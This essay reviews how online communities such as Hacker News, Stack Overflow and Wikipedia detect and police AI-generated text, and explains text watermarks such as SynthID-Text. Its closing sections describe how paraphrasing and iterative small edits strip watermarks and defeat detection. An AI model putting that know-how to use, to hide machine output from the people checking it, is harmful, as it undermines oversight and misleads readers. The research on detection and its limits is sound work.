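A group that discusses the evidence might do better than a single reader. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studies r/RealOrAI, where members work together to judge whether images, video and audio are AI-generated. Some submitters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, so commenters can't copy it. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the group's verdict and the answer, if it has one.

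Elmas compared the community's verdict with the correct answer for 285 items and found that the community was right about 72% of them. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items, which gives a false positive rate of 33% and a false negative rate of 20%. On a site where 5% of items were AI, a group with these error rates would be wrong about 89% of the time when it called an item AI. People who submit items as a challenge probably choose difficult ones, so the community may do better on ordinary material.

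Over the year, members misjudged more of the real items but caught more of the AI ones, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Counting only the AI items they caught would have suggested that they were improving.

Unlike accusers in an ordinary thread, members of the community must give reasons when they call an item AI, and they often learn the right answer afterwards. Discussion also seems to bring out better evidence. Only 4% of comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, while 70% relied on how it looked or sounded, but tracing came up about four times as often in the bot's summaries of the group's arguments.

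These results don't carry over directly to comments, because a photograph may have an earlier copy or a known photographer, while a short opinion can usually be traced only to the account that posted it. If a group that discusses its reasons still misjudges a third of real photos, videos and artworks, there is little reason to expect a lone accuser to do well with text.

### Hacker News's rule

Hacker News had long discouraged a similar accusation. It tells members in its guidelines not to insinuate that others are shills or foreign agents, because doing so "degrades discussion and is usually mistaken". It asks anyone who is worried to email the moderators, who will look at the data.

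Hacker News has also never allowed generated comments. In August 2025 dang, one of its moderators, was reluctant to add this rule to the guidelines because the subject was changing quickly and members were handling it well. According to AIToolly (2026), the site added a guideline on 11 March 2026: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans."

The ban on AI editing is partly a response to accusations. Hacker News moderator dang explained that some members use ChatGPT to fix a comment's grammar without realising how badly others will receive it. The moderators had seen many people "getting flamed" for this and wanted to protect those who worry about their English. In effect, the ban requires the writers to change their behaviour, although the hostility comes from the readers.

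The moderators enforce the rule by judgement. dang described Hacker News as a "spirit-of-the-law place" that avoids precise rules, and said the moderators have to apply this one with care. In about June 2026 dang told a member whose posts the site had classified as AI-generated that it was "impossible to know for sure". The moderators used imperfect measures anyway, because machine-written posts were flooding the site and members felt strongly about them. In most similar cases dang had looked into, the member had used a tool such as a grammar checker, which left traces in the text, and had not thought of it as AI editing.

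In *Hacker News Moderator Addresses AI-Generated Spam Comments and Response Strategy*, GaryBluto quotes the moderator tomhow, who asks members to flag suspicious comments and email the moderators instead of discussing them in the thread. This spares a wrongly suspected writer the public insult. In July 2026 dang also planned to ask members why they had flagged a post, with AI writing as one of the options. The moderators would then have a record of suspicions and could check how many were right in the cases where they learned the truth.

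### Objections to the rule

usefulposter's Hacker News thread *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans* had 1,582 comments after about a day. In it, a member with dyslexia who writes in a second language asked whether the rule covered grammar fixes. Other members had downvoted this person's comments, apparently for their style. Some people replied that readers prefer a writer's own words, and pointed to a non-native speaker whose original post was received better than the LLM-polished version. Another member, yellowapple, didn't believe them, and argued that people who once mocked dyslexic writers' mistakes now mock the tools that remove them.

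LessWrong members have raised the same objection. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* supports filtering out low-effort AI text, but points out that many non-native speakers come up with the ideas and write the draft themselves, and use a model only to check the language.

Hacker News's moderators say non-native speakers don't need AI to edit their comments. In mid-2025 dang wrote that these writers "nearly always do just fine" and that the site would be better off with what they originally wrote. The moderators may be right about Hacker News, but nobody seems to have tested this by showing readers the original and edited versions of the same comment. Their advice also doesn't help people whose own English sounds like a chatbot's to others. AskHistorians members who learned English in former Commonwealth countries can follow the rule exactly and still be accused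 of using AI.

It is also unclear what counts as editing. One member, edanm, asked whether the rule covers asking an AI for synonyms. Another, BeetleB, pointed out that moderators notice only the bad cases, since light corrections are invisible, and wished for a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop". A third, stalfie, predicted that the rule on AI writing would lead to paranoia and many false positives. Someone replied that people were learning to recognise each model's style. The matched test by Miklian and Katsos gives little support to that claim, at least for the people who make accusations.

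Other critics think readers should judge the idea and ignore who wrote it. An unsigned comment, *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, calls judging by authorship a genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an argument because of its origin. The comment's bullet points and closing summary resemble a chatbot's answer, but its argument is no better or worse if a chatbot wrote it.

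That is a fair point about whether an argument is sound, but people also come to a forum to question the writer. A member called grayclhn explained the difficulty in a reply to dang. When an AI-written document has a gap, the reader can't tell whether the author misunderstands the subject or missed the model's mistake. When it contains a surprising idea, the reader doesn't know whether the author can say more about it. Another member suggested pasting the document into an AI and asking the AI questions instead. This can work for questions about the subject, but not for questions about why the author left something out.

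Later in the same discussion, grayclhn wrote a long reply to a critic, then looked at the critic's comment history and regretted having replied to "a clearly ai-written comment". The critic, westurner, denied that an AI had written it, and other readers had no way to find out who was right.

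## The bans on AI text at Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Hacker News readers could not settle whether westurner's comment was machine-written, because they could check little except its style. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, readers can also run the code in an answer, and on Wikipedia they can open the source cited for a sentence. Volunteers on both sites have banned machine-written text, and then had to decide how much evidence a moderator needs before acting on a suspicion.

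### Stack Overflow's ban and the strike

Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), a report from The Verge, quotes their complaint that the answers had "a high rate of being incorrect". Members already voted down wrong answers, but ChatGPT's looked like good ones, so only someone who knew the subject could pick them out. The answers also took almost no effort to produce. If pasting an answer takes one minute and testing it takes ten, someone who pastes answers for an hour creates ten hours of work for others.

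The ban covered only Stack Overflow. Stack Exchange, the company that runs it, also runs many smaller question-and-answer sites, and a post in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* explains that the members of each site decided whether to ban ChatGPT there. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators on all its sites to stop removing posts or suspending people for suspected AI use, except in very limited circumstances. It argued that moderators were guessing wrong too often and that the suspensions were turning away people who had written their own answers.

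That was a reasonable worry, because several early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. But the instruction also kept a moderator from acting after watching one account post twenty fluent answers in an hour.

Ordinary members could easily have missed the change. *Why wasn't the new policy about AI generated content made more visible*, a question on the network's own discussion site, pointed out that Stack Overflow was still featuring its ChatGPT ban, which the company had probably overridden, and seemed to have no official post about the new policy.

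Moderators across the network went on strike on 5 June 2023. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strike to ambiguity in the AI rules, though the moderators also objected to the company's instructions. The strike ended in August with an agreement that let moderators remove machine-written posts again, based on kinds of evidence both sides accepted.

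The ban is no longer temporary. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), as it stood in July, forbids all use of generative AI in posts, including asking a model to "reword" an answer that a person wrote. A correct answer that its author has tested therefore breaks the rule if a model tidied the English. Running the code can't show who worded an answer, and answers are often short enough to make detectors less reliable. Pang and colleagues mention members who say moderators wrongly deleted their answers.

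### Did the ban improve the answers?

*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with r/AskProgramming, a Reddit programming community, before and after the ban. Relative to the Reddit community, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone, and earned more upvotes. Members also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

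The ban may not have improved answers or reduced the number of newcomers. It came only days after ChatGPT's launch, so if the launch affected the two sites differently, the difference would look like an effect of the ban. Chatbots also tend to write long, complex, upbeat answers, so the same result could mean that many people ignored the rule.

The researchers also used Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 as a second test, and report that it supports their findings. The block came months after ChatGPT's launch, which helps with the timing problem. However, it stopped Italians from using ChatGPT at all, while Stack Overflow's rule only stops people from posting what it writes.

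### Where the questions went

New questions on Stack Overflow fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, according to figures that Pang and colleagues cite, though December is probably a quiet month. People might have taken their questions to chatbots, machine-written answers might have made the site worse, or the site might have been shrinking anyway.

Pang and colleagues suggest that AI sped up an existing decline, and note that Stack Overflow laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023 because of reduced engagement. But ChatGPT was almost a year old by then, so the layoffs are weak evidence of an older trend. The size of the fall in questions is better evidence, because an older trend could explain all of it only if the number of questions had been halving every year. At that rate, the site would have received more than 400,000 questions in November 2020, far more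 than it has ever received in a month.

Studies of the first months after the launch give much smaller figures, and they disagree. Ibrahim and Zaki collected five of them to set beside their own:

| Where people asked | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Other activity on Stack Overflow | −14% |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
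| Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
| One test-preparation community | Its own earlier trend | No fall, and a rise in one kind of request |
| 26 Reddit advice communities (their own study) | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether old trends could produce such numbers by repeating their analysis at 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had launched on each one. They found "effects" as large as the published ones, though ChatGPT had not yet launched. Different kinds of communities grow and shrink at different rates, and researchers who ignore this when comparing them will attribute the difference to whatever event they are studying. Posts in curiosity communities such as r/tipofmytongue, where people ask for help remembering a film or a song, fell by 18.3% compared with the hobby communities after the real launch,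 but had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

The same kind of drift might explain a fall of 8% or even 25%, but it can't explain a site losing three quarters of its questions in two years. Ibrahim and Zaki ran their test on Reddit, so it doesn't show how much of the early fall on Stack Overflow was due to drift.

There is little evidence that bad machine-written answers drove people away. The Reddit study can't rule it out, because its weak detectors found no faster rise in machine-written comments in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. If the advice communities got no extra machine text, their steady numbers don't show how people would react to it. On Stack Overflow, answers got higher votes after the ban, which is slight evidence against the idea.

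The most likely explanation for Stack Overflow's decline is that programmers now ask chatbots. They can test a chatbot's code immediately, so they don't need to trust it much, and they don't have to wait for a stranger to reply. In a study by Burtch and colleagues, Stack Overflow lost 12% of its daily visits and more than 10% of its questions after ChatGPT's launch, while activity in Reddit's developer communities held steady. Both sites attract people who write software, but Stack Overflow discourages the conversation that is central to Reddit.

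The 217 respondents to a survey by Pang and colleagues increasingly turned to AI for convenience, although they trusted its accuracy less than a community's. They still took complex, ambiguous or sensitive questions to people.

The researchers also interviewed 11 people about the strain on these communities. All were current users, so the interviews reveal more about what bothers those who stay than about why others left. The most active respondents tended to want stricter moderation and labels, and some wanted no AI at all, while those who mostly read were content to let the strongest sites survive. Pang and colleagues also think companies have hurt their own sites in seeking revenue, by breaking the sense of give and take that motivates volunteers. When Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, for example, members protested how their data would be used.

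Careful writers on Stack Overflow, unlike those in the lemons model, may be running out of questions worth answering. That could happen even if everyone could immediately recognize machine-written posts.

### Wikipedia's path to a ban

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and its central safeguard is a rule called verifiability. A claim should have a source, and a reader who opens the source should find the claim there. Chatbots are good at producing sentences that appear to meet this rule. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, reports that detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles in August 2024. The researchers had set the detectors so that they would wrongly flag 1% of older articles, so roughly one percentage point of that 5% was probably error.

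Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a week of discussion, but in August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete some machine-written articles immediately. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that being able to generate a lot of bogus content quickly "is problematic if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". The Verge's *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes a reviewer who supported the rule and described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

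The rule accepts only a few signs as grounds for speedy deletion. One is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as a line handing over the requested article or a remark about when its training ended. The others are references that don't exist and citations that have nothing to do with the subject. Anyone who had read the draft and looked up its references would have removed these, so they show that nobody checked the article, and that is a stronger objection than a model having written it. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up, even a very high detector score does not justify speedy deletion.

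On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors took the small next step of adopting a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in full in Willison, 2025). Someone could still paste five generated paragraphs into an existing article. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder.

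The broader ban followed on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that the translator must know the original language well enough to confirm the translation, remove anything the model made up and check the original article's sources.

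GovTech's *What website is prohibiting AI use in writing articles?* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while Adair describes overwhelming support in a discussion of more than 40 editors. The exact tally matters less than it would in an election, because Wikipedia's editors weigh arguments as well as votes. But the participants were a tiny fraction of the English Wikipedia's editors, and they were probably the ones who clean up AI text.

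The translation exception may be the harder one to police, because an editor has to read both languages to find errors. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes an organisation called OKA that relied mostly on low-paid contractors in poorer countries and told them to paste articles into popular chatbots. Its instructions warned them not to change the content without checking it, but errors still got in.

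### What editors accept as proof

The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so editors need more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" to justify sanctions. It advises them to check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content rules and to look at the person's recent edits.

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for that caution. The study compared the explanations Wikipedia editors gave when they marked pages as AI-generated with survey answers from 74 school and university students in Vermont. The students took a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while the editors looked for enthusiasm and promotional language. An encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral, so praise stands out there, whereas a flat tone stands out in a student's own writing. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people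 often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting and may be wrong about who wrote it.

Their data also give the best picture of enforcement. Editors placed the "AI-generated" notice on English Wikipedia pages 11,882 times between October 2024 and September 2026. They placed 2,717 of these in the first 14 months, or about 190 a month. In the ten months from December 2025, the average was nearly five times that, at about 920 a month. Three editors placed about 70% of the notices, so the increase may reflect their effort and doesn't show that machine text also grew fivefold.

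Before December 2025, only 52 notices gave a reason. Since then about 65% have, but the reasons have become shorter, and a growing share only link to the noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI use. Editors may be getting lazy, or they may be doing what the guideline asks. If a discussion has established that someone pasted chatbot text into thirty articles, a link to it is better evidence than a comment on the wording of one of them.

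Wikipedia uses software to help find AI text. Since December 2025 a filter has logged edits that show possible signs of it, and in September 2026 editors added a filter for citations that may have come from a chatbot. That month Wikipedia also began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot into its English editor, and in October it extended the warning to other languages. The hidden data is good evidence of copying, regardless of how the text reads. But retyping the text removes the data, so the warning will mostly reach people who didn't know the rule or weren't trying to hide anything.

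### Checking the claims instead of the author

Wikipedia's article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once contained an AI-written passage with German and French references. Both sources were real, but neither addressed the point it was cited for, and 林 reports that the French one was about a different species. A chatbot could write that passage in seconds, but an editor had to find two specialist texts and read them in two languages to discover that they didn't support it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them.

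Wiki Education, a nonprofit that gets university students to write for Wikipedia as coursework, runs its participants' edits through the AI-text detector Pangram. The detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the nonprofit's review of its experience up to 2025. Most of the flagged articles cited real sources, but when staff checked them, they found that more than two thirds of the articles made claims that the sources didn't contain.

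It now treats a flag as a reason to check. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Staff take the flagged text out of the live article, if it has got that far.
2. They ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the passage in the source that supports it.
3. If the student can do this, the text may go back. If not, it stays out.

Someone who has read the sources can answer in a few minutes, while someone who pasted the text has to do the reading they skipped. A student whom Pangram flags by mistake can therefore clear their name, which the people accused on Hacker News and Reddit could not do. Since an honest writer who is flagged loses a few minutes instead of being banned, the organisation can act on weaker evidence. Its procedure is more lenient than the March guideline in one respect, because generated text that passes the check may stay.

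The share of student work that Pangram flags peaked in the spring of 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Wiki Education credits its training and its emails to students, which began that autumn. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education admits that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

Checking like this works because Wikipedia editors are supposed to rely on sources rather than their own experience. When an editor writes that a river is 90 kilometres long, readers can check the figure against the survey cited in the footnote. If the figures match, it doesn't matter to the reader whether a model wrote the sentence. The r/ChangeMyView account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother could not cite a source for readers to check.

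Running code from a Stack Overflow answer shows that it works today on one example, but not that it is secure or will still work in the next version of the language. Readers depend on votes and the answerer's experience to judge those things. This is one reason a rule about authorship makes more sense there than it would for a proof.

Even on Wikipedia, knowing something about the author saves time, because nobody checks every footnote. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer and a longtime editor, explains that editors used to judge how far to trust newcomers by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. A chatbot supplies both, along with the neutral tone that people promoting a company or a cause once had to work at. Ross adds that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly,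 which has made even obscure articles worth manipulating.

Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history with Wikipedia assignments, has noticed that chatbots tend to use free web pages rather than books or paywalled research. An article based on those sources can leave out what specialists think even if every sentence is accurate, so checking each sentence won't catch the problem. The rent control argument whose author never searched for facts on the other side has the same weakness.

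Wikipedia's sources may also be machine-written. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports on a joint effort by Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, and the French news site Next, which has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Some of those references may support true statements, but an editor who finds the claim in the cited source, as Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires, will still not know whether a reporter ever looked into it.

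## Google's SynthID-Text and other text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it survives retyping, unlike the hidden data that Wikipedia's warning about pasted chatbot text depends on. A program adds the pattern while the model writes, and whoever holds the secret key can test for it later. The test doesn't rely on recognizing a chatbot's style, so people who write unusual or formal English should be no more likely than others to be falsely flagged.

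### The green list

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) uses the example "My favorite tropical fruit is", which a model might continue with mango (50%), lychee (30%), papaya (15%) or durian (5%). Any of the four makes a sensible sentence, so a program can influence the draw without readers noticing.

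*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest way to watermark text. Before the model draws each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then favours the green tokens. The lists look random and change from token to token, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them.

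The program raises the scores of green tokens instead of forbidding red ones, because a ban would produce bad text. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but it would be banned about half the time. With a typical setting, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If mango and durian are green, mango's probability rises from 50% to 82%. If lychee and papaya are green, it falls to 13%. But a token with a 99.9% probability stays above 99% even when it is red, so the boost has little effect where there is only one good choice.

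To test a text, the key holder counts its green tokens and compares the total with what chance would produce:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

where *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The result is a distance from chance, measured in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if z is above 4, which should happen to about 3 human texts in 100,000.

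Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a watermarked model picks green tokens 70% of the time. A 200-token text from the model then has about 140 green tokens on average, where chance would give 100, so z = 40 / √50 = 5.7. Fewer than one human text in 50 million would score that high. A 20-token comment has 14 green tokens on average, where chance would give 10, so z = 4 / √5 = 1.8. About 6% of human comments of that length have at least 14 green tokens. A forum that received 7,000 such human comments a day and flagged every one with at least 14 green tokens would wrongly flag about 400 of them.

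Keeping the threshold at 4 protects those people, but the test then misses nearly all short marked comments:

| Tokens | Rough number of words | Typical z | Marked texts with z above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 1.8 | Under 1% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 100 | 75 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 200 | 150 | 5.7 | 96% |
| 400 | 300 | 8.0 | Over 99.9% |

A stronger preference for green tokens helps only a little with short comments. In a test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, about 80% of the tokens were green, and the program detected 98.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens. A 20-token comment with the same share of green tokens would score only 2.7.

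A forum could avoid the length problem by testing an account's comments together. Ten 20-token comments score 5.7, the same as one 200-token text. A watermark test also largely avoids the unfairness that pooling causes with ordinary detectors, because nobody's natural style follows a secret list. A favourite phrase is an exception because it gets the same colours each time its writer uses it, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Pooling works less well on members who write some of their own comments. If the account also has ten human comments of the same length, the score drops from 5.7 to 4.0.

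### Google's tournament

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a more elaborate method, SynthID-Text, in the journal Nature in October 2024. Omidi and colleagues describe how it chooses each token:

1. The program combines the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, a number that controls the next steps.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament, as if someone had tossed a coin for each one.
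3. The program draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token such as mango can fill many of the places.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties. The model writes the token that wins the last round.

Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, so the 30 rounds in the published tests would need more than a billion. In practice a program can skip the draws and calculate how the tournament changes the probabilities. After one round, the probability of a token *x* is

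p′(*x*) = p(*x*) × (1 + g(*x*) − *S*),

where p(*x*) is the probability the model gave it, g(*x*) is its score, and *S* is the total probability of all the tokens that score 1. The table applies this to the fruit example:

| Token | Model's probability | If mango and durian score 1 | If lychee and papaya score 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Lychee | 30% | 13.5% | 46.5% | 30% |
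| Papaya | 15% | 6.75% | 23.25% | 15% |
| Durian | 5% | 7.25% | 2.75% | 5% |

The average matches the model's own probabilities exactly, because every set of scores has an equally likely opposite and the two cancel out. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this holds for any number of rounds. This version of SynthID-Text is called "non-distortionary", which means that, averaged over all possible seeds, the model picks each token as often as it would without a watermark. The green list does not have this property, and in the same two cases it averages 47% for mango and 32% for lychee. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes a distorting version of SynthID-Text. That version puts more than two tokens in each match, which makes the watermark stronger but changes the probabilities.

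Watermarks also let the key holder exceed the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues calculated for detector performance, which is low when machine text is nearly identical to human text. The key holder can detect an extra difference that grows with every token. The limit still applies to a reader without the key, because to that reader a short non-distorting text looks like the model's ordinary output.

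### How much signal a text carries

The simplest test for SynthID-Text averages the scores of all the tokens over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and marked text averages more. Omidi and colleagues show that, in a given round, the expected score of the chosen token is

(3 − *C*) / 4,

where *C* is the chance that two candidates in that round are the same token. For the fruits in the first round, *C* is 0.365 and the expected score is 0.66. After "Barack", nearly all the candidates are "Obama", so *C* is close to 1 and the expected score is close to 0.5, the same as for human text.

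Low-entropy text, which leaves the model little choice, carries almost no mark under any of these schemes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a line of computer code as an example. *SynthID*, Google's documentation for developers, says the mark is weaker in factual answers. These weaknesses would limit the mark's use on Stack Overflow, where many answers are short pieces of code.

Later rounds also add less evidence than early ones because more of the surviving candidates are copies of the same token. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that one of SynthID-Text's tests gives later rounds less weight for this reason.

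In the published comparison that Omidi and colleagues cite, SynthID-Text caught 85% of watermarked texts of 400 tokens while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The best existing method caught 73%. The comparison used Gemma 7B, a small Google model, to answer questions from a collection called ELI5. If 500 of a forum's 10,000 posts were watermarked texts like these, the test would catch 425 of them and wrongly flag 95 other posts, so 18% of the flags would be wrong. Pangram's error rates on reviews in the Chicago audit would produce a smaller share of wrong flags. A stricter threshold for SynthID-Text would reduce the false flags but miss more of the watermarked texts.

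Forum comments are often much shorter than 400 tokens. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind says the watermark works on as few as three sentences and gets more reliable on longer texts. Research on "short" texts often uses longer ones than that. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), for example, starts its short-text robustness tests at 300 tokens, or about 225 words. The typical comment in the Zurich experiment was about that long, and most comments people write on Reddit are probably shorter. *TTMark* (2026) marks pairs of tokens instead of single ones to get more signal from short texts, since a pair offers more combinations to choose from.

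### The live test and current use

Before relying on the watermark, Google DeepMind tested whether users would notice it. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* reports that the company randomly sent requests to either the ordinary Gemini chatbot or one that added watermarks, for a total of 20 million interactions. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two. A smaller group compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side on qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, and also showed no significant preference.

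The test was large and randomized, so it is good evidence that the watermark does not make Gemini's answers noticeably worse. The test doesn't show how often the watermark survives when someone edits an answer and posts it on a forum.

At first, Google watermarked text from the Gemini app and website but not text that developers generated through its programming interface (API). *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that looks for signs of a watermark by sending a model many requests, without needing the key. The test detected SynthID-Text on a Gemma model that the researchers had watermarked themselves, but found no sign of it in text from the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

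Text from the Gemini API now carries a SynthID watermark, according to a Google representative in a 2026 discussion on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The representative first said it had no watermark, then corrected this after checking with colleagues. Google does not publish the date when it started marking each model's text. Many forum bots and writing tools get their text from an API, so their output may now carry a watermark that their developers don't know about.

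### Who can run the test

Forum moderators can't test a comment for Google's watermark. Google opened a public SynthID website in October 2026, and *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as an easy way to identify content from Google and its partners. But *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site accepts only images, video and audio. An early version, announced in Google's *SynthID Detector* (2025), accepted text, but only selected testers could use it. Google said on its developer forum that it was developing text support for a separate detection service but had no release date.

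Developers can also download SynthID-Text and its detector, but that version tests only for marks that they added with their own keys.

Google has a reason to be careful about who can test text. If anyone could test a comment, people trying to hide AI writing could keep editing until the test no longer found the mark. Releasing the key would be even riskier because, as Google warns in its documentation, others could then easily copy the mark. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a public-key watermark that anyone can test for but only the holder of a private key can add. This would help prevent forgery, but people could still use the test to check their edits.

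If Google does let forums test text, moderators will also need to know how strong the evidence is. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Google's detectors gave outsiders only a yes-or-no answer, with no score. A forum with few machine-written posts needs a stricter threshold than a forum with many, and moderators can't set a threshold without a score.

SynthID-Text can also use a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, instead uses a z-score, because a trained detector's results depend on its training examples. The z-score's false positive rate can be derived mathematically. If people use the result to accuse someone, a trained detector could bring back the unfairness toward unusual writers that a watermark should avoid.

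### Rewriting and translation

A watermark can survive small edits if the text is long enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which someone changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. Each change can turn two tokens red, because a token's colour depends on the one before it, but 600 green tokens remain and z is still 6.3. Changing a fifth of a 100-token comment in the same way lowers z to 2.0, which is too low to flag.

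SynthID-Text makes its seed from groups of five tokens by default, so changing one token disturbs the scores of up to five. According to Google's documentation, longer groups make the watermark easier to detect but more fragile.

Rewriting the whole text reduces detection much more. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested ten watermarks, including SynthID-Text, against edits, paraphrasing and translation. According to Tamim and Khan's summary of its results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), detection of SynthID texts fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every watermark. In a later test, reported in *AliMark* (2026), four programs paraphrased texts with a green-list mark. Detection fell from 100% to 0.2% or less, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

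Tamim and Khan also ran their own experiment, and its results were worse even without rewriting. They generated 30 texts with each of three watermarks and asked whether the results could serve as evidence in court. The SynthID detector missed 24 of the 30 unedited SynthID texts and wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts. They also paraphrased each watermarked text several times. The SynthID detector missed 58 of the 59 usable paraphrases of texts it had caught before.

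The results on unedited text probably reflect the settings more than watermarking itself. Tamim and Khan used an open-source copy of SynthID-Text, not Google's own system, with a fixed threshold close to the average score of human text. Most of the missed texts scored in the range the detector labels "uncertain". Their green-list test also missed 70% of unedited texts, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues missed fewer than 2% of theirs. The experiment does show that a watermark can fail badly if it isn't adjusted to the model and the length of the text.

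Some newer watermarks give words with similar meanings similar scores, so paraphrasing disturbs the pattern less. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports the highest detection rates after translation among the methods it compared, but still describes paraphrasing and translation as major challenges.

### Why a determined person can remove any mark

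Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that better engineering can't fully solve this problem. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as copying and pasting or a few edits. Their theorem states that strong watermarks are impossible if the person removing the mark has two things:

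- **A way to judge quality.** The person can tell whether a changed text answers the original request as well as the marked one did.
- **A way to make small changes.** Each change has a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a long series of changes can reach most of the other good answers.

The proof describes a random walk in which a person repeatedly makes a small change to the text and keeps it if the text is still as good. Marked texts have to be a small share of all the good answers, because otherwise the test would often flag unmarked ones. So after enough steps, the walk almost certainly ends at an unmarked text of the same quality. The person doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the company uses.

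Zhang and colleagues tried to remove three watermarks from text written by Llama 2 7B, using models weaker than GPT-4 to change the text and judge the changes. The average z-scores for detecting the watermarks fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6. GPT-4 then compared the original and changed texts on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Its average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

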